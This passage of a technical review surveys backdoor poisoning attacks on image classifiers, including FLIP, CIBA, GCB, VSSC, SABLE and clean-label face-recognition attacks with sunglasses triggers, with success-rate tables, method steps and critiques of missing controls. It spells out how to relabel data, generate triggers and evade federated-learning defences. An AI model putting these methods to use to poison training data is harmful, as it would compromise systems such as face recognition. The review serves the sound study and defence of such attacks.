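The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The ASR covers only triggered trucks, and the clean accuracy is for the wave pattern.

| False labels | Share of training set | Clean accuracy | ASR, wave pattern | ASR, patches in four corners | ASR, three pixels |
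|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The first row gives a baseline that many natural-trigger experiments lack. A clean model almost never labels a truck with the wave pattern as a deer, so the false labels must have caused the figures in the later rows. The attack was weaker when Jha and colleagues used images from every class except the target, and it largely failed with the three-pixel trigger.

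It is still unclear why false labels on clean photographs can teach a network a pattern that none of the photographs contains. Jha and colleagues relabelled the images whose pixels most resembled the pattern, but this worked about as poorly as choosing images at random, so simple resemblance does not explain the effect.

It is also unclear how much the attacker needs to know about the victim's network. Jha and colleagues designed labels with one residual network, a common type of image classifier, and reached 98% on a different one. Xu and colleagues found that FLIP reached 86.3% on a network similar to its experts but only 3.4% on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. The two results may not conflict, because Xu and colleagues attacked all the non-target classes at once, which is harder.

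The "annotator" can also be another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student network on the outputs of an existing teacher network. An ordinary backdoor does not transfer to the student. In one test, the teacher had an ASR of 99.9% and the student 0.2%. Jha and colleagues showed that a backdoor can transfer if the attacker designs the teacher's outputs with FLIP's search. The attack is stronger in this setting because the outputs can remain mixtures of classes.

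### Checking FLIP's labels

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam repeated the wave-pattern attack with false labels on 3% of the training set. The attack success rate was 99.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%, close to the original results.

They also tested a way to find the false labels. DINOv2, a public network trained on unlabeled web images, turned each training image into a list of numbers. They averaged these lists for each label, then removed images that were much closer to another label's average than to their own label's. In the truck-to-deer attack, removing 6% of the training set and retraining cut the ASR to 0.2%. For three other pairs of classes, the ASR fell from 94–99% to about 24%.

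This check works because DINOv2 never trained on the false labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, a similar check using the backdoored model's own representation of the images, which training had already fitted to those labels, did barely better than chance. DINOv2 recognises CIFAR-10's classes very well, so the check may be less useful for medical scans or other unfamiliar images. An attacker can also choose false labels that avoid the check. In the dog-to-cat attack, it then caught only 1.4% of them, but this choice also made the attack weaker.

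### A trigger in nine pixels

CIBA needs no expert models. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker looks only at the 3 × 3 square of pixels in the bottom-right corner and calculates a score:

g(x) = sum over the red, green and blue channels of K ⊙ corner of x.

K is a 3 × 3 grid of random weights, and ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring 5% of the training images as "frog" and uses the lowest score in that group as the threshold for the trigger. Rong and colleagues keep the rule simple so that the network learns it before any other feature the relabelled images share.

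About 5% of new images will already score above the threshold. The attacker can push others over it by slightly changing the corner. Since the score is a weighted sum, the smallest change that works is proportional to K.

With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues report an ASR of 89.9% for untouched images that already had the feature and 48.2% for edited ones. With a transformer, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%. On MNIST, edited images did better than natural ones, at 76.6% against 61.1%. The limit on the size of the edit explains part of the difficulty with edited images. When the researchers optimised K so that smaller edits would be enough, edited images succeeded more often and natural ones less often.

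CIBA's trigger is natural only in that it occurs in unedited photographs. It isn't meaningful content, and a person could neither recognise it nor arrange a scene to produce it. It also depends on the position of a few pixels in the corner of the image. Many developers randomly flip and crop images during training, which moves those pixels, and Rong and colleagues acknowledge that complicated changes of this kind could severely disrupt the attack.

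### Why label-only attacks lose accuracy

CIB and CIBA use features that ordinary test images share, so accidental activation lowers clean accuracy, as with any semantic trigger. For a single-label model, the loss is at most about

share of images outside the target class × share of those with the feature × rate at which the backdoor fires on them.

For CIBA on CIFAR-10, the estimated loss of accuracy is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.899 ≈ 0.04, or about four percentage points. The true loss would be a little smaller, because a clean model would also have misclassified some of these images. Rong and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

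A rarer feature would reduce the loss but leave fewer images to relabel. When Rong and colleagues lowered the poison rate to 2% of the training set, most of their edited images stopped working.

FLIP lowers the model's accuracy for a different reason, since its trigger is absent from ordinary images. Most of the images it mislabels belong to one class, although the method does not require this. Dey and Islam counted 1,297 trucks among 1,500 mislabelled images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so about 26% of them had the wrong label, and the model became worse at recognising trucks in general.

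Average accuracy hides most of this damage. Xu and colleagues found that FLIP with one source class lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points, but lowered accuracy on the source class by 13.3 points. That class makes up a tenth of the test set, so it accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.7 points. A user who checked each class separately would probably notice the drop.

In the conference version of their paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that the accuracy loss is directly proportional to the poison rate. FLIP's loss grew faster, roughly quadrupling from 0.65 to 2.51 points when the number of false labels tripled from 500 to 1,500.

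### How GCB searches for a trigger

GCB aims to reduce the loss by finding a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. Xu and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Existence:** the feature must already occur in the training images, because the attacker cannot add it.
- **Separability:** images with the feature must be easy to tell from images without it, so that a few false labels are enough.
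- **Irrelevancy:** the feature should have little to do with the correct label, so that learning it does not interfere with ordinary classification.

The search uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN, an earlier variant, gives the generator an extra code and adds a recognition network that predicts the code from the generated image.

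GCB's conditional version uses a code c that is either 0 or 1. The generator G receives a real image x, the code and the image's true label y, and produces a repainted image x̂ = G(x, c, y). The discriminator D and the recognition network Q also receive the label. Training adjusts G and Q to minimise, and D to maximise,

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ E[log Q(c | x̂, y)].

E is the average over images and codes. D gives the probability that an image is real, so the first two terms are high when D distinguishes real images from repainted ones. The generator lowers the second term by making its output look like a real image with that label, which helps meet the existence requirement.

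In the third term, Q(c | x̂, y) is the probability that Q assigns to the correct code. The term is low when Q can easily identify the code G used, so both networks have a lower loss if code 1 produces a clear visual difference from code 0, which provides separability. The constant λ sets the weight of separability relative to realism, and was 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

The discriminator receives the true label to encourage the generator to change a feature unrelated to the class. If the generator used code 1 to turn every picture into a horse, the discriminator would receive horse pictures labelled "cat" and could easily reject them. Training also draws the code independently of the label, which encourages the generator to change something that varies within each class, such as the background colour. The extended version of the paper notes that this does not guarantee a feature unrelated to the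 label.

After training, the attacker uses Q to score the real training images outside the target class:

s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the score runs from −1 to 1. If Q gives an image a 95% probability of having code 1, the image scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images as the target class. A poison rate of 0.5% of CIFAR-10's source pool is 225 of 45,000 images.

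At inference, the attacker gives the generator a new image and its true label, and sets the code to 1. Someone who has just photographed a truck knows the label, but an automated attack would have to guess it. Xu and colleagues did not test the attack with guessed labels.

The search mostly found colour changes. On MNIST it found a change in stroke thickness, and on a face dataset a change in background colour. A different learning rate once produced a frame around the image instead of a colour change. The attacker therefore does not fully control the trigger and learns what it looks like only after the search.

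### A lower bound on the success rate

Xu and colleagues prove that

ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

Here δ is the victim model's error on photographs like those the attacker relabelled, meaning the share it does not assign to the target class. The quantity ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of these photographs and of the repainted test images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images.

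The proof applies the definition of ε to the set of images that the victim model assigns to the target class. A photograph like the relabelled ones falls in this set with probability 1 − δ, so a repainted image falls in it with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. This second probability is the ASR.

Suppose δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.05. The model assigns 97% of photographs like the relabelled ones to the target class, and the rate for the repainted images can be at most five percentage points lower. The ASR is therefore at least 1 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 92%.

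Although correct, the bound probably does not explain why GCB works so well. Xu and colleagues suggest that the repainted images show the feature more strongly than the relabelled photographs. If so, the two groups are easy to tell apart and ε could be large. With ε = 0.6 and the same δ, the bound guarantees an ASR of only 37%, even if the true ASR is close to 100%. In their training curves, the ASR on repainted test images rose to nearly 100% within four epochs, while success on the relabelled training images lagged. This suggests that the exaggerated feature activates the backdoor more easily than the natural one.

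The bound also does not cover clean accuracy. A small δ means that the backdoor fires on most ordinary photographs with the feature. This lowers GCB's clean accuracy only slightly because the feature is rare. At a source-pool poison rate of 0.5%, such photographs make up about 0.45% of CIFAR-10's test images, so accidental activation can lower accuracy by no more than about half a point.

### How well GCB works

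On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report an ASR of 97.9% (100% in another table) with a source-pool poison rate of 0.5% and an accuracy loss of less than one point. Across six datasets, the average ASR at this rate was 92.1%, with an accuracy loss of 0.6 points. An existing label-only attack needed a poison rate of 10% to reach an ASR of 50.9%, and it reduced accuracy by 8.6 points. GCB's backdoor also survived most of the defences they tested.

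An annotator may see only part of a dataset. With access to 10% of the training data, GCB still reached 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. FLIP reached 20.4% and 1.3% with the same access.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 9.0% without the discriminator. When they dropped the recognition term and relabelled the darkest images, the ASR was 42.9%. Removing the true label from all the networks left the ASR almost unchanged at 98.9%, but it damaged the content of the repainted images.

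They measured this damage by training new classifiers on repainted images with correct labels. These classifiers were 91.2% accurate when the generator had received the true label and 14.3% accurate when it had not, compared with 93.9% for classifiers trained and tested on ordinary images. A generator given the correct label could add clues about it to the image, so the 91.2% figure does not prove that the original content survived. Asking people to identify the repainted objects would be a better test.

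A clean model's predictions on the repainted images would also be useful. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 98.5% with a source-pool poison rate of 0.1%, or 45 false labels. The backdoor may be that easy to learn, or the repainting alone may push some images towards the target class. Xu and colleagues include a clean baseline for two other tasks, predicting an image's colour values and labelling each of its pixels, and in both the attack clearly worked because of the false labels. The CIFAR-100 results suggest the same, because the ASR rose from 45.9% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 96.7% at 1%.

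The comparison with CIB shows the trade-off most clearly. Xu and colleagues ran both attacks on multi-label photographs at a 5% poison rate. Precision below means average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR | Precision, all classes | Precision, source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | CIB | 87.5% | 91.8% | 74.8% |
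| VOC07 | GCB | 67.5% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| VOC12 | CIB | 85.2% | 91.3% | 72.6% |
| VOC12 | GCB | 70.1% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

On VOC07, CIB's ASR was 20 points higher than GCB's, but its precision on the source class was almost 19 points lower. CIB's ASR also varied more with the choice of trigger, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points compared with 7.2 for GCB.

CIB can work without anyone editing an image because ordinary test photographs contain its trigger, but this is also partly why it loses precision. An annotator could therefore use CIB to fool a camera they cannot access. GCB keeps its precision by using a rarer or weaker natural feature and exaggerating it at inference, so the attacker must be able to alter the image before the model receives it. Xu and colleagues tested GCB only with repainted images, so it is unknown how often an unedited photograph would activate its backdoor.

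## Trigger objects added by image-editing models

An attacker who can add images to the training set, not just relabel existing ones, can use an image-editing model to create pictures containing the trigger object. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* points out that poisoning 5% of ImageNet's 1.3 million images would take 65,000 such pictures, far too many for most attackers to collect by hand. The model can produce them by adding the object to existing pictures, and the object looks a little different each time.

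### How VSSC adds a red flower

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, built an automatic version of this process, called VSSC after the four properties in the title. In their main example, a classifier distinguishes 15 breeds of dog, the trigger is a red flower and the target class is the Maltese. The attacker supplies poisoned pictures but has no control over the training. The process has four steps:

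1. **Choose an object.** The language model GPT-4 receives the class names and suggests common objects that would look natural in pictures of every class. The attacker tries each suggestion on 15 pictures per class, and keeps it if more than half of the edits succeed.
2. **Edit the photographs.** An editing model receives a photograph and an instruction to add the flower. It picks a position and fits the flower's size and lighting to the scene.
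3. **Check the result.** GPT-4 answers whether the picture contains the flower and whether the flower suits the background. If either answer is no, the attacker changes the editor's settings and tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.
4. **Relabel the picture.** The attacker labels the edited picture "Maltese", whatever breed it shows.

Many objects fail the first step. For a dataset with 11 kinds of food, GPT-4 suggested 14 objects, but only nuts, strawberries, herbs and blueberries passed. The editing model successfully added nuts to 86% of the trial pictures, but ice cubes to only 5%. The researchers also tested a bowl, which had failed the first step with a success rate of 24%. They aimed to poison 10% of the training set with it but reached only 8.34%. The check in step 3 raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 10 percentage points.

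The main experiments poisoned 5% of the training set, which for the dog dataset is 975 of 19,500 pictures. The dataset has 1,300 genuine pictures of Maltese dogs, so if all the poisoned pictures came from other breeds, about 43% of the pictures labelled "Maltese" would show the wrong breed, even if the flowers looked natural.

### Edited, printed and real triggers

Wang and colleagues tested the backdoor on edited, printed and real pictures. They made the edited pictures by the same process as the training images. To make the printed pictures, they printed edited ones and photographed the prints with a phone. The real pictures were photographs of actual objects, 100 per trigger, most taken with a phone and the rest collected from social media. The table shows the ASR for one architecture.

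| Trigger | Edited, 5% poisoned | Printed, 5% poisoned | Real, 5% poisoned | Real, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 95.7% | 97.6% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness (dogs) | 89.7% | Not reported | 61% | 83% |
| Nuts (food) | 93.9% | 93.3% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry (food) | 91.2% | Not reported | 62% | 83% |

Printing barely changed the attack success rate (ASR) of the added objects, while the stamped square's ASR on the dog pictures fell from 99.6% to zero. Judging from the percentages, this test used only 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, but the difference between the two triggers is too large to be chance.

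The researchers also blurred the edited pictures, compressed them heavily and added noise. They show the dog classifier's results only in a chart, where VSSC was the most robust overall of nine attacks. When a butterfly was the trigger for an object detector, the ASR stayed above 80% under all three distortions.

Real objects triggered the backdoor much less reliably. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 59–68% across both architectures, roughly 30 points lower than on edited pictures. It rose to 68–79% with 10% poisoned and 72–83% with 20%.

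At 30%, the second architecture scored 100% on both food triggers, up from 72% and 75%. This jump is suspicious because the poisoned pictures now outnumbered an average food class by about three to one, so the model may have started to label almost any phone photograph of food "bread", the target class. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy on real food photographs, which would settle this.

A test on face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, compared editing with pasting. The trigger was a pair of green glasses, and 1% of the training set was poisoned. On digital pictures, the ASR was 91.3% with pasted glasses and 91.1% with edited ones. When volunteers wore real glasses, the ASR was 63.3% for the model trained on pasted glasses and 80.5% for the one trained on edited glasses. The pasted cut-outs showed the same pair the volunteers wore, so the variety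 in the edited glasses seems to have mattered more than an exact likeness. Two attacks that appear to have failed completely still scored about 49% on this measure, so the gap is wider than it looks.

With 10% of an object detector's training set poisoned, a real lemon or beach ball made the detector miss about 98% of the objects in a photograph. When the attacker instead wanted every object labelled "aeroplane", the ASR was 70% to 74%.

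### Sunglasses in federated learning

In March 2026, *Beyond Corner Patches* described SABLE, an attack on federated learning that uses edited triggers. The attackers used the editing model MGIE to put black sunglasses on people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier sorted the portraits by hair colour, and the attackers wanted it to label anyone in sunglasses as black-haired. In another experiment, they added a small blue cap above German stop signs so that the model would mistake them for a different right-of-way sign.

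Eight participants trained in every round, and two of them were malicious. Each attacker had 300 edited portraits or 100 edited signs, so about 7.5% of all the portraits and 5% of all the signs were poisoned.

Because the attackers made the poisoned pictures themselves, they had the original of each one. SABLE uses these pairs in the quantity that the attackers minimise during training:

classification error + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × distance from the shared model.

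The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two added terms. For an original picture x and its edited version x′, the separation term is

max(0, δ − ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²),

where φ is the network's internal representation of a picture just before the last layer. The term is positive while the two representations are close together, and falls to zero once their squared distance reaches δ. This teaches the network to treat the sunglasses as an important difference between two otherwise identical portraits. The last term keeps the attackers' weights close to those of the shared model, so that their updates do not stand out. SABLE also borrows *Neurotoxin*'s method of avoiding the weights that matter most for clean data.

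The researchers compared SABLE with a plain attack that trains on the same edited pictures without these additions. It resembles the original federated attack without model replacement. They tested both against five ways of combining updates:

- **FedAvg** takes a plain average.
- **Trimmed Mean** drops the most extreme values of each weight before averaging.
- **MultiKrum** averages only the updates that are closest to the others.
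- **FLAME** looks for clusters of similar updates and limits or discards suspicious ones.
- **FilterFL** isolates what each update adds to the model and excludes parts that resemble a backdoor.

Each cell gives the ASR of the plain attack, then that of SABLE.

| Rule | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Stop signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2%, 81.3% | 91.6%, 91.7% | 96.6%, 100% |
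| Trimmed Mean | 80.0%, 86.5% | 84.7%, 83.6% | 97.8%, 99.4% |
| MultiKrum | 52.1%, 84.5% | 79.1%, 94.5% | 63.4%, 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3%, 59.8% | 70.3%, 80.2% | 98.8%, 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1%, 87.8% | 57.6%, 78.1% | 89.8%, 90.0% |

SABLE's additions improved the attack most under MultiKrum and made little difference under plain averaging, which does not filter out attackers. SABLE sometimes lowered clean accuracy. With ResNet-18 and MultiKrum, it was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the honest participants trained.

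Despite the paper's title, none of its experiments uses a corner patch. Both attacks in the table use the same edited triggers, so the results show the value of SABLE's training method but provide little evidence on whether sunglasses get past these rules more easily than a stamped square would. The paper concludes that tests with corner patches underestimate the threat from natural triggers. That may well be true, but showing it would require running SABLE with a patch.

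The attackers also made up a quarter of the participants, which is a lot for a system with thousands of devices. In a separate test with ten participants, ASR rose with the number of attackers and reached 100% under FedAvg, Trimmed Mean and MultiKrum when four of the ten were malicious.

### Black or white sunglasses

In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) followed up their work on SABLE by changing only the trigger's colour. They used MGIE to add black or white sunglasses, or black or white face masks, to the same portraits. Two of the ten participants were malicious. Each had 300 edited pictures, and together these made up 6% of all the training images. They tested the plain attack with no defence, and SABLE against MultiKrum.

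| Trigger | Change of label | No defence: black | No defence: white | MultiKrum: black | MultiKrum: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black hair to blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask | Blond hair to black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Black hair to blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Blond hair to black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

Mask colour alone changed the ASR by 3.6 to 8.6 points without a defence and by 2.8 to 14.3 points with one. The 14.3-point gap is unreliable because the black mask's results in that setting had a standard deviation of 35 points. The direction of the effect is more convincing than the size of any single gap, since in all eight comparisons the white mask worked better when the target was blond hair and the black mask worked better when it was black hair.

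Herath and colleagues conclude that a trigger works better when its colour is closer to the target class. A simpler possible explanation is that a large white mask makes any hair-colour classifier slightly more likely to predict "blond", even without poisoning. The study has no clean baseline to rule this out.

Each model was also tested only on the colour it had trained on. Training a model on black sunglasses and testing it on white ones would show how general the trigger is. If the ASR stayed high, the model would have learned something like "sunglasses". If it fell sharply, the model would have learned something closer to "a dark band across the eyes".

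### The object or the editor's traces

Editing confounds all these experiments. Many editing models rebuild the whole picture, which can leave faint regularities even in areas that look unchanged. In VSSC and SABLE, every edited training picture had the target label, and no clean picture had been through the editor. A network could therefore learn to recognise the editing and ignore the flower, much as a composite backdoor can learn the cropping edge. A network that learned either one could produce a high ASR on edited test pictures.

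People are poor judges of whether such traces exist. Wang and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to distinguish 10 dog pictures with a harness added by editing from 10 with a real one. The volunteers were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Networks can be far more sensitive. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* reports that an unpoisoned detector distinguished real faces from generated ones with 99.99% accuracy, although wholly generated faces may be easier to recognise than edited photographs.

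That paper also includes the control that the other attacks lack. Its backdoor makes the detector classify a generated face as real if the face has an unusually broad smile. The attackers generated each face with and without the added smile, and correctly labelled the version without it as fake. When they left out the faces without the added smile, the detector tended to classify all of their generated faces as real, with or without the smile. This happened even though the training set already included thousands of correctly labelled fakes from the same type of generator.

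With the control in place and a poison rate of 2.78%, the detector accepted 97.7% of faces with the added smile and correctly rejected 99.4% of those without it. A weaker smile made a worse trigger because many ordinary generated faces smile too. In one test with a weaker smile, also making the faces look younger raised the ASR from 86.3% to 95.1%.

The same control would work for the red flower. The attacker, or a researcher studying the attack, could have the editor add another object, such as a blue mug, to a few hundred training pictures of dogs and keep their correct labels. The presence of editing would then no longer predict the label "Maltese". Researchers could also test the finished model, without changing its training, on pictures to which the editor had added mugs. If the model labelled many of them "Maltese", it would be responding at least partly to the editing.

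Unedited photographs contain no editing traces, so they can show whether a backdoor depends on those traces. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* tested a five-class model with "dog" as the target and 5% of the training set poisoned. A tennis ball had an ASR of 76.8% on edited pictures and 80.5% on real photographs, so the backdoor did not need the editor's traces. However, tennis balls are common in pictures of dogs, and an unpoisoned model might already lean towards "dog" when one is present. Books are a better test in this respect, and their ASR was 75.6% on edited pictures and 66.5% on real ones. The researchers attribute the drop to real books varying in colour and thickness, whereas tennis balls look much alike.

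Accuracy on real photographs without a trigger was also lower, at about 80% compared with 93% to 94% on ImageNet pictures, so unfamiliar scenes probably account for some of the drop. When the researchers generated whole pictures from text instead of editing photographs, this accuracy was only 56% to 64%, which makes the ASR figures for those models hard to interpret.

VSSC's results also suggest that the model learned more than editing traces. An ASR of about 60% on real objects is hard to explain otherwise. Printing and rephotographing a picture should destroy most fine pixel patterns, yet it did not weaken the backdoor. Broader patterns in the edits would survive printing, such as the flower's position, size and redness. These patterns, together with unfamiliar dogs and backgrounds, probably explain most of the 30-point gap between edited and real triggers. The gap may now be smaller, because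 more advanced editors gave a higher ASR on real objects in the researchers' comparison and editing models have improved considerably since 2023.

The evidence for SABLE is weaker. The colour study suggests that the visible object matters, because the same editor made both the black and the white versions and presumably left similar traces in each. But SABLE's separation term rewards any difference between an original and its edited copy, including the editor's traces. Passing both images through the editor before comparing them would remove that incentive.

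*Beyond Corner Patches* describes an attacker who wears sunglasses in front of a camera, but all the triggered test images in both this paper and the colour study were edited. CelebA's annotations mark the people who wear glasses, so the researchers could easily have found photos of real sunglasses to test.

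## Sunglasses and accidental activation in face recognition

Two groups of researchers photographed volunteers to measure how often real sunglasses activate a backdoor, and how often it fires on people who have no part in the attack. In face recognition, accidental activation can happen in three ways:

- Someone wears the true trigger by chance.
- Someone wears a look-alike, such as a different pair of sunglasses.
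- The attacker wants the backdoor to work for one person only, but it also fires when other people wear the trigger.

### Nine accessories on ten faces

In *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), later published as *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers wearing nine accessories, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, face tattoos and earrings. Each attack used ordinary dirty-label poisoning with one accessory as the trigger. The researchers repeated it with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results.

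The sunglasses, the bandana and a large white sticker each had an ASR above 95%, with clean accuracy above 97%. The main tests poisoned 30% of the training set, which left few pictures for measuring the ASR. Each volunteer posed for 40 ordinary photographs and 144 with accessories, or about 16 per accessory. At a 30% poison rate, about 137 of the 160 sunglasses pictures would go into training, leaving 23 for testing. A 10% rate would leave more than 120 sunglasses pictures for testing, and it gave similar results for all three triggers.

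The researchers then added 65 public figures to the training set, without poisoning any of their pictures. The bandana still had an ASR of 97.7% and the sunglasses 91.2%, but the sticker fell to 72.9%.

Earrings were much less effective, with an ASR of about 70% in the ten-person test. Hair sometimes covers earrings, so the researchers digitally added identical, fully visible ones to every picture, but the ASR fell to 41%. The problem was the earrings' position, because a face-recognition network learns to rely mostly on the face itself and not on what surrounds it. Moving the black earrings to the middle of the face raised the ASR from 71% to 93%, and moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered it from 96% to 75%.

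An ineffective trigger can also cause errors when nobody is wearing it. If the network doesn't learn to recognize the earrings, it has to learn something else that the poisoned pictures share, which Wenger and colleagues think is the volunteers' own facial features. It may then identify a volunteer as the target even without earrings. The test with 65 public figures supports this. With sparkly earrings as the trigger, clean accuracy was 96.5% for the public figures, whose pictures the attackers had not poisoned, but 79.8% for the volunteers.

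### Hats, headbands and other people's sunglasses

To measure how often objects resembling the trigger set off the backdoor, the researchers photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. The false positive rate is the share of these pictures that a backdoored model assigned to the target.

The bandana backdoor had a false positive rate above 50% for more than half of the 26 accessories, and hats and headbands of several colours were among the worst. The sunglasses backdoor had an average false positive rate of 20%. Only one of the 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested ever activated it.

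The clean training data explains why scarves and masks, oddly, set off a sunglasses backdoor more often than other sunglasses do. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their correctly labelled photographs, so the network learned that eyewear alone does not indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three and retrained the network, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average activation rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%.

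Removing three people also left fewer classes and less clean data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of eyeglasses. With seven classes instead of ten, random guessing would pick the target 14% of the time instead of 10%. This difference is far too small to explain a jump from almost zero to 100%, so the eyeglasses are probably the main cause.

The rates for masks and scarves are harder to interpret without an unpoisoned model for comparison, because a mask hides half the face and would cause some mistakes anyway.

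These results mean that the attacker does not fully control what the trigger is. The same poisoned photographs produced a backdoor for one pair of sunglasses when added to one dataset and for sunglasses in general when added to another. Someone who contributes pictures to a company's dataset usually cannot see the rest of it, so they cannot know which backdoor the model will learn.

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by also supplying correctly labelled pictures of objects that resemble the trigger. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, each labelled with the wearer's real name. This greatly reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them. An attack that used a tinted camera filter as its trigger included randomly tinted images with correct labels for the same reason. The method works only for similar-looking triggers that the attacker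 anticipates.

A more distinctive object would have fewer look-alikes, but guards and other people would be more likely to notice it.

### A backdoor for one person

In the attack above, anyone who opens the target's folder of training pictures will see other people wearing sunglasses. A clean-label attack from a second group avoids this by using training pictures that do not contain the trigger. Its backdoor is also meant to work for only one other person, called the source.

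Suppose that Bob wants a face-recognition system to identify him as Alice when he wears his sunglasses. The most effective version of the attack has three steps:

1. Bob photographs himself in the sunglasses. These pictures never enter the training set.
2. Using his own copy of a similar network, he calculates how its weights would change if it trained on these pictures with the label "Alice". This direction of change is called the gradient.
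3. He makes slight changes to the pixels in some of Alice's photographs until training on them, with their correct label, would change the weights in nearly the same direction.

The company that trains on Alice's altered photographs therefore moves its network towards the backdoor without using a picture of Bob in sunglasses. FLIP uses a similar idea, but imitates the effect of triggered images by changing labels instead of pixels.

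In their strongest setting, the researchers let each pixel's colour values change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes of this size can leave visible grain, so the researchers also developed a method that smooths the changes and concentrates them in brighter parts of the picture.

They tested the attack on a dataset of 21,238 face images showing ten volunteers and seven accessories. They also tried it on animal pictures, using a tennis ball as the trigger to get cats labelled as foxes. The table shows the average ASR over ten runs in the strongest setting. The poison rate appears to be a share of the target class's training images.

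| Trigger | Layers the victim trains | ASR, 5% poisoned | ASR, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses (faces) | All | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| Sunglasses (faces) | Last only | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Tennis ball (animals) | All | 9.6% | 17.8% |
| Tennis ball (animals) | Last only | 75.6% | 88.4% |

With sunglasses, the clean-label attack did about as well as the dirty-label one, but its success depended heavily on the limit on pixel changes. With 10% poisoned and all layers trained, halving that limit to 8 cut the ASR from 97.8% to 51.4%, with wide variation between runs.

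The tennis ball did much worse, especially when the victim trained the whole network. The researchers think this is because the ball appears in different places from one picture to the next, while sunglasses are always over the eyes. Using three networks instead of one to design the pixel changes, and retraining those networks during the process, raised the ASR only from 17.8% to 29.7%. The results for sunglasses are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work with objects that have no fixed position.

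A high ASR can also include errors unrelated to the attack. For one pair of volunteers, the ASR was already 26.21% before the researchers injected any trigger images. They attribute this to dataset bias, and hand-picked the two people for their main sunglasses test to avoid the problem. Sunglasses hide the eyes, so an ordinary model may well confuse two people whose lower faces look alike.

### Why other people still set it off

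The attack is meant to work only for Bob because the gradient in step 2 comes only from pictures of him. To match that gradient, the pixel changes in Alice's photographs have to carry traces of both his face and the sunglasses.

The researchers checked this by removing every picture of the source person from the training set and relabelling the altered pictures of the target, with pixel changes of up to 32, as the source. A model trained on this data recognised 75% of the real photographs of the source person. It did not identify any of 200 celebrity portraits as that person, so it was not giving the label to every unfamiliar face.

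The researchers measured accidental activation on 8,104 of the dataset's images. They calculated how often the model identifies the source person as the target when that person wears a look-alike of the trigger, and how often it identifies anyone else as the target when they wear the true trigger. The table shows both rates for the original attack and for a version designed to "repel" other people from the target class.

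| Trigger | Version of the attack | Source person wearing a look-alike | Other people wearing the true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Original | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| Sunglasses | With repel terms | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Fake beard | Original | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Fake beard | With repel terms | 49.7% | 3.9% |

On average, other people in the attacker's sunglasses were about seven times less likely than the source person to be misidentified as the target. But an average can hide a serious problem for one person. There were eight volunteers besides the source and the target, so if the model misidentified one of them every time and the others never, the average would be 12.5%.

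The repel terms change the quantity that the attacker minimises. For each picture of another person wearing the trigger, they add

error for the correct name − error for the target's name.

Minimising this sum makes the model more likely to name the person correctly and less likely to name them as the target. The sum includes no pictures of look-alikes, so their false positive rate hardly changed.

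The attacker needs pictures of other people wearing the trigger, which the researchers suggest making by pasting a digital accessory onto ordinary photographs. But a system with thousands of users will include many people whose pictures the attacker does not have, and the tests do not show how well the repel terms protect those people.

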